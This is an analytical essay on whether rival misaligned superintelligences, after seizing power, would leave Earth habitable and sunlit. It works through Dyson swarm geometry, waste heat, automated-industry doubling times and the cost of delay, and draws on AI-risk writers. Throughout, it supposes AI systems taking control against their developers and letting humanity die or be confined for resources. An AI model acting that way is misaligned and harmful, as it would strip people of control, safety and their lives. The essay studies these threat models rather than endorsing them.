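# Whether competing superintelligences would leave Earth and sunlight to humanity

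## The question and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether, if several superintelligences held power and did not value people, any of them would leave humanity a habitable planet and the sunlight that falls on it.

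Those who are hopeful point out that Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System and that nearly all of the Sun's light misses it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted in a keynote, summarised in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), that AIs would notice how much more there is to use in space than in the biosphere and would expand outwards. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, expects people and AIs to compete for land for a while, then separate once AIs find better energy supplies off the planet. The economics writer Noah Smith, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), proposes developing space faster so that people and AIs compete less over scarce resources.

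Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied that having abundant resources gives nobody a reason to give some away. He pictures AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm, until they capture most or all of its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and an AI with no interest in anything on Earth would get nothing in return. A man with $170 billion likewise does not give a stranger $77, the same share of his wealth, merely because he can.

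Yudkowsky disputes the inference that we are safe because the Solar System is large. He grants that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive on a tiny fraction of the available energy. His reply therefore leaves open a second version of the hopeful claim, that sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very weak motive would be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued this in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano wrote that because so few resources are involved, a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than what an AI gains by killing people.

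### What has to have happened already

The question arises only if AI systems have taken effective control, they are misaligned, and more than one AI faction (a single system or a group that acts as one) holds power. People who work on the subject dispute all three assumptions. An answer would describe what follows if they hold, but would not be evidence that they will.

The question first assumes that AIs take control. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding power they gain through deals with humans that they mostly honour. It is uncertain whether AI will ever be capable of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly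 all tasks by 2047 at 50%. It also cites sceptics, who point out that even the most brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the book's central thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

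A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers intended. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the strictest case, an AI that assigns zero weight to human welfare. Greenblatt's definition covers AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, which can include an AI that seizes the world and still cares about people slightly. An AI that gives human welfare zero weight won't spend any resources on keeping people alive unless somebody else gives it a reason to. One that gives it a weight of one in a billion would do so if it took few enough resources. "Misaligned" has to cover both, since the dispute is partly about which kind of AI training would produce. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that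 would justify confidence that an AI won't care at all.

The question also assumes that there would be more than one faction. A commenter objected that Soares's talk of "the AI" presupposes a single system in charge of the world. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and he suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. Another participant in the discussion put the probability of several competing groups at no more than 80%, and expected them to unite against humans anyway, much as colonial powers fought one another and still conquered everyone else. Even many AIs might amount to one faction, because a coordinated regime acts like a single agent whatever its membership, as Jessica Taylor points out in *On Eating the Sun* (2025).

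Rivalry might also help people. In one of Thompson's models, humans can move from one AI's territory to another's. Competition restrains each AI because taking too much from people drives them away, and the AI loses their future output. This works only if people produce something that the AIs want and could not get more efficiently by using the land and sunlight themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that, and he is probably right about AIs with their own automated factories. In that case, Earth's prospects depend on how much would be lost by sparing it and who would lose it.

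Some people in this debate doubt that the answer should change anyone's plans. Greenblatt says that moving from 25% to 90% expected deaths after a takeover probably shouldn't alter what a person does now, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, regard survival after a takeover as a niche scenario that distracts from preventing one. But as a critic of Soares's post observed, most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, so the question isn't niche to them.

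### Four things that "spared" can mean

Writers who say that AIs might spare humanity have at least four different outcomes in mind:

- AIs leave Earth alone. Nobody mines the planet or shades it, and AI industry grows somewhere else.
- AIs keep Earth habitable. They may build on the planet and change it, so long as air, water and temperature stay within what people can live with.
- AIs keep people alive in shelters while the planet outside becomes uninhabitable.
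- AIs keep people only as digital copies, made by scanning their brains.

Sparing Earth means leaving the planet habitable and sunlit for people. If people survived only in shelters or in computer memory, Earth would not have been spared.

Earth could keep all of its sunlight and still become uninhabitable. Industry gives off heat, and beyond a certain amount of energy use (the waste-heat limit) Earth would grow too hot for people even without a Dyson swarm. Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation a much more important and more plausible threat than the swarm. Taylor expects advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers, other machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. A gap in the swarm would then not be enough, and Earth would need another source of light, which would make it a borderline case of being spared.

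An AI with a faint wish to keep people alive has no particular need to keep their planet, which is a difficulty for the hopeful side. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of all the resources that the AIs could ever obtain. Keeping people physically alive would take even less, and keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would run all of humanity. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing the food would take a good deal more. Greenblatt says a very small motive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans while it keeps people in a shelter, or scans and uploads them.

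Writers also disagree about which of these outcomes count as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and otherwise as survival. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* puts a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions in the same category as outright extinction. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he classes such possibilities as exotic afterlives. Two people can agree on everything AIs would do and still report very different chances that humanity "survives", so comparing their numbers requires knowing what each counts as survival.

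### A share of everything, or a lead over a rival

Greenblatt's billionth is a fraction of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still get to. Because space is expanding, the longer a probe waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach. An AI that spared Earth would lose a little sunlight and some raw material, but Greenblatt thinks its main loss would be time, because it would have to build more slowly or more carefully at the start and its probes would leave later. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano, asking what it would take to keep Earth livable, also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The reachable universe shrinks over billions of years, so a month's delay would put only a tiny share of it out of reach.

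Even an AI without rivals might consider the absolute amount it would give up by leaving Earth to humanity, rather than the share of its total resources. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that weighed Earth against that galaxy might conclude that it would be giving up a great deal.

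Rivals change the calculation, because what matters to each faction is its standing against the others. Suppose that machines build more machines, so that each faction's industry doubles in size over a fixed period, called its doubling time. Two factions start out equal, both with a doubling time of one year, and one loses a month for Earth's sake. It will be about 6% smaller than its rival for as long as both go on doubling. If the doubling time is one month, it will be half its rival's size. A month's delay that loses less than a billionth of the reachable universe would then halve the faction's relative strength, possibly just before a war.

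Christiano himself wrote that going a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI society as a whole but can win one actor a much larger share of the total. This led him to a bleaker view of rivalry than his remarks on the resources needed to spare humanity might suggest, and he thought conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt makes a similar exception to his optimism for AIs in a massive industrial race that they fail to coordinate, but only if keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also worry about selection, because an industrial boom that opens up new resources may reward whoever is most willing to grab them first, and so favour the least scrupulous.

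The two sides of the dispute can therefore both be right about how much AIs would give up by sparing Earth. It may be less than a billionth of everything they will ever own, and still be too much for one faction to give up if its rivals give up nothing. But if sparing Earth sets every faction back by the same month, none falls behind the others.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all of the evidence about how several would compete is indirect. Physics provides the firmest numbers, such as how much sunlight reaches Earth and how much heat the planet can shed, but these don't show what an AI would want. Estimates of how fast an automated industry could double extrapolate from existing factories and organisms. Arguments about motives, bargaining theory and models of selection all depend on premises about the agents involved, and a reader who rejects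 the premises can reject the conclusions. In historical races for resources that anyone could take, the competitors were human and usually needed other humans. Researchers can run experiments on today's AI systems, but these are not superintelligences and have no industry of their own to expand. Forecasts assign probabilities to the whole chain of events. The best-known ones come from Greenblatt, who calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and from Christiano and Soares, who both said they had not thought about the matter much.

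## What share of the available resources Earth and its sunlight are

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth's share of the light is the area of the planet's disc divided by the area of an imaginary sphere, centred on the Sun, that passes through Earth. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, the share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/d)² / 4

Earth's radius at the equator is 6,378 km, and its distance from the Sun, d, is 149.6 million km, or one astronomical unit (AU). Earth therefore intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. This matches the figure Yudkowsky got from a chatbot, which he checked only for roughly the right number of zeros.

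A calculation in watts gives the same answer. *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (Prša, Harmanec and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard values that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2015. Sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Sun's total output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth's disc covers 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it catches about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is again 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. This confirms little more than the arithmetic, because astronomers calculate the Sun's output from sunlight measured at Earth's distance. They know that output to better than one part in a thousand, though, which leaves little room for dispute about the fraction.

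### Earth as raw material

An AI might want Earth's matter more than its sunlight, and Earth has a much larger share of the solar system's matter than of the Sun's light. Lumen Learning's *Physical and Orbital Data for the Planets* gives masses for the eight planets that add up to about 447 Earths, including 318 for Jupiter. Earth is therefore about 0.22% of the planets' mass. Its mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, based on figures in IMCCE's *Numbers about the solar system III*, and even that fraction is about 6,600 times Earth's share of the sunlight.

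If an AI needs rock and metal, Earth makes up an even larger share of the available material. Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars together have a little less than twice Earth's mass, so Earth accounts for slightly more than half of the total. The giant planets also contain rock, but it lies under thousands of kilometres of hydrogen and other light materials. Lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter's gravity also takes nearly thirty times as much energy as lifting it out of Earth's. All the moons and asteroids together have only about a tenth of Earth's mass.

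In *On Eating the Sun*, Taylor counts the energy in mass itself, and by that measure the Sun holds almost all the energy within four light-years. But Earth's matter contains about 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that will fall on the planet over the next five billion years. Nobody knows how to release more than a small part of that energy, but an AI that could do so would give up much more by leaving Earth intact than by letting sunlight reach it.

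### What a Dyson swarm would have to leave open

Yudkowsky pictures a shell of solar collectors with a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth. If the shell were at Earth's distance from the Sun, a hole the size of Earth's disc would be enough. Builders might well prefer to put the collectors closer in, for example at about Mercury's distance of 0.39 AU, where each square metre gets between six and seven times as much light.

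But Earth's present sunlight comes from the Sun's whole disc, which is 695,700 km in radius. The beam of light that reaches Earth from that disc narrows from the Sun's radius to Earth's. At the shell, 39% of the way to Earth, the beam is still about 427,000 km in radius (0.61 × 695,700 + 0.39 × 6,378), which is more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. An opening of that size would take up 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the shell, nearly 30,000 times Earth's share of the light, and nearly all of the light that came through it would miss Earth.

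A smaller hole would dim the Sun as seen from Earth. A hole 2,500 km in radius would give Earth about one part in 29,000 of its present sunlight, far too little to grow anything. A hole of that size would be large enough if the Sun were a point.

The opening also has to move as Earth orbits the Sun. Earth takes a year to complete an orbit and a collector at 0.39 AU takes about 89 days, so collectors would keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun. They could steer around it, or turn edge-on for the few hours each crossing takes. Any that could do neither would have to stay permanently out of the whole ring that the line sweeps out over a year.

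If the Sun were a point, the ring would take up R/d, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, of the sphere. For the real Sun, the ring has to be as tall as the opening, so it would take up about 0.7%. Keeping the ring empty would also be awkward, because every ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. Something other than gravity, such as the pressure of sunlight on very thin sheets, would have to hold the collectors off that plane.

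A second set of collectors, beyond Earth's orbit, could in principle recover most of these losses by catching nearly all the light that went past the planet. The total loss would then fall back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In the forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, the poster wondered how Earth would fare if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the Solar System into a swarm. The poster mentions a commenter's reply that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few resources, in which case the gap wouldn't matter. But no mirror can look brighter than the surface of the Sun, so mirrors stationed among the inner collectors would have to fill as much of Earth's sky as the Sun does now. They would therefore be about as large as the gap they replaced.

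Lamps would work better because they can be placed near Earth and powered from any part of the swarm. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) describes people living on the outside of a shell, with artificial lighting or pipes that carry starlight through. If collectors turn a fifth of the sunlight they catch into electricity, and lamps turn half of that back into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the swarm's light. That is ten times as much as a perfect gap would take, but still very little. It is more doubtful whether a planet lit by lamps counts as spared.

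### Heat from the collectors

A swarm that lets sunlight through could still make Earth uninhabitable, because the swarm gives off heat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated how a swarm of solar cells would affect Earth's temperature and concluded that life could persist on Earth only if the swarm extended beyond Earth's orbit. Smaller swarms either run too hot for the cells to work well or interfere too much with Earth's sunlight, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. But a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K, which would kill everyone.

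Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 AU. It would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, as pv magazine reports, and turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 K. People would still need a way to control the planet's temperature.

This design captures 78% less light than a complete swarm at the same distance. It also uses 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about two-fifths of Mercury's mass. Mercury is mostly iron and is unlikely to contain that much silicon, so the builders would probably have to get the rest from Venus or Earth.

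Inner collectors raise a similar problem, because nearly all the energy a swarm uses ends up as heat. If a complete swarm at 0.39 AU shed its heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as many watts as it does today, but as infrared. Letting ordinary sunlight through a gap as well would roughly double the total and warm the planet by something like 50 K. To avoid this, the builders would have to point their radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit, or let the infrared keep Earth warm and supply only the light that plants and people need.

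An AI could probably avoid most of the loss in Peters's design. A larger swarm would run cooler and warm Earth less, though it would need more material, and a superintelligence may well find arrangements that one physicist did not consider. His result does show that the small fraction is not automatic. Yudkowsky compared Earth's sunlight to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and the same scale gives an idea of how much depends on the design:

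| Arrangement | Share of the swarm's light given up | Out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that actually strikes Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Lamps that replace all of Earth's sunlight | about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | about $770 |
| Moving opening at 0.39 AU, no collectors farther out | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanently empty ring at 0.39 AU, Sun treated as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
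| Permanently empty ring at 0.39 AU, Sun's whole disc visible | 0.7% | $1.2 billion |
| Peters's partial swarm, compared with a complete one at 2.13 AU | 78% | $133 billion |

An AI could leave Earth its sunlight while giving up few resources if it planned for this from the start and maintained the swarm afterwards, since dead collectors would drift into the gap. If it began planning for Earth only when the swarm was half built, it might have to give up much more.

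### Keeping people without keeping Earth

Greenblatt estimates in his notes for Redwood Research that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of all resources. This is only coincidentally similar to Yudkowsky's figure for Earth's share of sunlight, because Greenblatt's is a fraction of everything AIs could eventually reach, not of one star's light. If AIs could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, Earth's sunlight would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of all the starlight. Almost all of Greenblatt's estimate must therefore come from something other than sunlight, chiefly the time lost to slower industrial expansion.

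Preserving people but not Earth would take even less. Greenblatt estimates that it would take probably well under a billionth of all resources to keep people physically alive, and perhaps a trillionth or less to keep them as digital copies.

Earth receives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts for all human bodies covers only the energy in the food people eat, and is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. If crops under lamps turned 1% of the light into food, feeding everyone would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts of light, a hundred times as much. Air, water and cooling would add to this, but the total would probably still be hundreds of times less than the sunlight Earth receives. There is no comparable figure for digital copies, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to run one.

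An AI that wanted to keep people alive, and cared even slightly how much energy it used to do so, would have a reason to keep them in shelters rather than on a planet. This would save only a tiny part of its available energy. But the hopeful argument assumes that tiny preferences are decisive when little is at stake, and that would also apply to a tiny preference for saving energy. Only a wish to keep Earth itself, or to let people live where they want, could outweigh that preference.

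Physical calculations give a rough upper limit on what an AI with the whole Sun at its disposal would have to give up to leave Earth and its sunlight to humanity, whatever the AI wants. For a well-designed swarm of solar collectors, that limit is extremely low.

### When nearly everything is still on Earth

No AI will start out able to use the Sun's whole output. Humanity uses about 18.5 trillion watts, roughly five parts in a hundred trillion of that output, and nearly all of its mines, power plants and factories are on Earth. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The first 13 doublings would bring it to roughly the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth, and an industry confined to Earth would make the planet uninhabitable before then.

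During that early period, Earth holds nearly all the resources that anyone can use. A commenter under *On Eating the Sun* thought that an AI that spared Earth would mainly give up the chance to bulldoze the planet at once and turn it into the most efficient industrial base possible.

Current plans for data centres in orbit suggest that most computing will at first be on Earth. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). But sending a kilogram to orbit costs about $1,500, and Forethought estimates that this would have to fall to around $100 for an orbital data centre to cost no more than one on Earth. In its slow scenario, about 1,095 launches in 2031 put 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, while forecasts for construction on the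 ground reach perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. Kathleen Curlee, who studies the US space economy at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that she doesn't think the promised dates of 2030 or 2035 are possible.

Forethought is more optimistic about the rest of the 2030s, when it thinks space could house much or even most of the new computing capacity. For its estimates, it also assumes that no transformative AI arrives, so they are not forecasts of what a superintelligence could do. I expect a superintelligence to move faster than today's rocket companies.

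However, a faction that expanded faster would still have to start on Earth. Satellites built in the next few years will carry chips made on Earth from materials mined there, and will launch from Earth. Unless somebody has already built a self-sufficient industry elsewhere, a faction that left the planet alone from its first day in power would give up almost everything it could use. It could instead use part of Earth for a while and keep the rest habitable, as people do now. How much it gave up would then depend on how much faster it could have grown by using the whole planet.

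## How fast an automated industry could double

An automated industry grows by using its output to expand. Robots dig ore, run power plants and build factories, and the factories make more robots. If technology stays the same and materials don't run short, each doubling takes as long as the last. Today's industry can't grow like this because it needs human workers, who can't be made in factories.

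A faction that starts a month later than an equal rival ends up 2% smaller if industry doubles every three years, and 95% smaller if it doubles every week. Published estimates of the doubling time cover that whole range.

### From human workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought that they describe as rough, expect growth to speed up in three stages, beginning after AI has automated most mental work:

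- AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice as they work.
- Robots and other machines replace the workers, until a network of factories can reproduce itself without human help.
- Nanotechnology takes over, meaning machines built at the scale of atoms, which could copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build.

One estimate is that AI could raise physical output about tenfold, once, by directing human workers. The best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Moving office workers to manual jobs might double output again. Using the upper figure for workers, these gains multiply to twelve, which is rounded down to ten. The comparisons between workers and between firms come from real data, but the best firms probably employ many of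 the best workers, so multiplying the two counts some of the gain twice. Because the gain depends on human labor, an AI faction at this stage would still need people.

### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's machinery and unlimited AI labour to run it. They prefer to calculate how long factories take to produce as much value as their equipment and buildings are worth. US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, which gives about two years. They cite the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and print both figures in billions, but they must mean trillions, because all US private plant and equipment is worth about $27 trillion and manufacturing can't be a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't change the result, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

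They then shorten two years to "roughly 1 year or less", mainly because they think superhuman AI management could make factories two to four times as productive. Nobody has measured that gain. The ratio also leaves out the output of new factories, which would start producing before the two years were up. Including it would cut the doubling time to about 17 months, although replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it again. More seriously, much of what US factories make is food, medicine and other goods that no factory can use as equipment, and the ratio omits the mines and power plants that factories depend on.

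Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years because a fast-growing industry has to build new factories quickly instead of renting existing ones. They then lower it to about a year because nobody would have to pay for human mental work.

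How quickly a robot pays for itself is a poor guide to how quickly an automated economy could double. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, but he expects an automated economy to take about a year to double. The payback time depends on human wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. Building more robots also takes power, materials and a lot of other machinery.

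Davidson and Hadshar themselves put less weight on the payback method. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

### Counting the mines and power plants

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, fills the gap with US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. The output of that mix has to cover materials, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new capital:

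x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For every dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the equipment that wears out, and K the equipment and buildings needed. The growth rate is g, so the doubling time is 0.69/g.

Binder adds the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates.

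This is the best-supported of the estimates of about a year, because the tables record how real industries work. But it assumes that machines that don't yet exist replace every worker. In Binder's earlier results, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at today's factory hours from about 15 months to just over two years. This seems to contradict his claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly.

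Computing is an especially uncertain part of the calculation. Binder's central figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain comes from an estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that builders could make up for long lead times by expanding capacity further, but added that he had not investigated this in detail. The objection seems serious for at least the first few doublings.

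Raw materials look less likely to stop growth. Mining is about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing the rest of the economy. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

Today's solar panels, which are built to last for decades, take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. That by itself would rule out much faster growth on solar power. But as Binder discusses in Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a fast-growing economy would do better with cheap, disposable infrastructure. Lighter panels could generate the energy used to make them sooner.

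In a forum post about the interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder has shown such growth to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That is a fair objection to a forecast, but it matters less here because the question already assumes AIs that can do without human workers. Another commenter doubts that an economy could double every month, because no human would want a new car every other day. However, AI factions competing for power would not need human customers.

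### The slow start

Production of the most common kinds of robot has so far taken years to double, though some newer kinds have grown much faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how quickly annual production of five kinds of robot grew between 2022 and 2025:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
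|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |

The average is about three years, though an average of such different rates doesn't mean much. These are the only doubling times in the debate that come from actual robot production, but they reflect demand as much as how fast factories could grow. Denain and Rivière also mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, and assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. Their figures therefore can't rule out a one-year doubling time for an industry without these constraints.

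Wars show how fast human industry can grow when demand is almost unlimited. US fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once the country mobilised, doubling every eight months. Denain and Rivière suggest, by analogy with several such cases, that production of arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months. But wartime governments converted car factories to make military vehicles. Output of one product can grow that fast by taking over machines and workers from others, which an entire economy cannot do.

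A sudden expansion would first have to wait for factories to be built or converted. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere a new factory usually takes at least two years, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

The next constraint would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is 30 times current humanoid production, or about five doublings. Reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise supply 10 to 30 times. If the surge came at the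 end of 2027, they are fairly confident that production would reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they find 5 to 10 million plausible.

Even with robots to do all the work, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at its maximum rate immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder (2026) models the shift toward making more machinery, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Under his most plausible assumptions, energy production takes four to five years to double. In a typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production takes longer because power plants require a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy.

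Binder assumes that people's consumption never falls below today's level. A misaligned AI could let it fall, and its industry would presumably grow somewhat faster. Scrapping houses and shops for parts wouldn't help much, since Binder finds that reusing existing capital saves a few months at most, even with unrealistically good recycling. An AI that let people starve could also take over the farms, vehicles and power supplies that keep them alive, but his analysis excludes this. Keeping people alive would therefore slow a faction most at the beginning, when people's needs take up a large share of the economy.

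### Whether growth would speed up

An industry that doubles every year can shorten its doubling time by learning to build more cheaply. Economists describe this with learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have already made. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times cumulative production has to double before costs halve:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve costs |
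|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

If robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Their figure for robots comes from an investment firm that gives no raw data. Their figures for chips, farming and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending instead of units made. Their other figures come from real production records, but they extend them far beyond the range anyone has observed.

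If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit has to end it.

Davidson and Hadshar use sunlight to estimate that limit. If each robot used 100 watts, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids ever made. By the time there were that many robots, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning curve. No industry could double in less than a second, so at least the steepest of these curves must stop holding long before that point.

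A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, and humanoid robots can double that many times only because they are so rare today. The rest of industry is already large. After only about 13 doublings, human energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. By then, the doubling time would be about three weeks if the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, three months if it doubled after every fifth, and six months if it doubled after every tenth, which is the slow end of the range for energy. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and other machines might learn more slowly than robots and hold growth back.

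### Flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the most advanced machines could reproduce by looking at how fast living things do. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot doublings.

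An automated industry might double faster or slower than a population of fruit flies. Evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so engineers might beat it. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industry has to extract metal from rock, which takes far more energy per kilogram. This objection applies less to duckweed, a small floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and still doubles in a few days. But duckweed only has to copy itself, while an AI faction would also need chips, rockets and power lines.

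## What a delay costs one AI and what it costs a rival

If sparing Earth made an AI's industry start later or grow more slowly, how much the AI lost would depend on whether it had a rival.

### One AI with no rival

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach any galaxy within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year each year, so the volume inside it shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion a year. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three become unreachable every year.

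A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion out of reach, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, so an AI that waited a month would most likely lose none, with a small chance of losing a whole group.

The loss from a delay stays small for a very long time. Ord estimates that 1% of the galaxies now within reach would be lost after 50 million years, 20% after a billion years and 80% after ten billion. Everything beyond our own group of 55 galaxies would be out of reach only after about 150 billion years.

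Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. At Ord's rate, an AI loses a trillionth of the reachable universe if it is delayed by about two days and a billionth if it is delayed by five years, so the delay of about a month that Christiano expects falls within his range. Even a full year, which Greenblatt considers very unlikely, would lose only a fifth of a billionth. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt modelled the delay in detail, but this hardly matters for an AI with no rival, because even a thousand-year delay would lose it only one part in five million.

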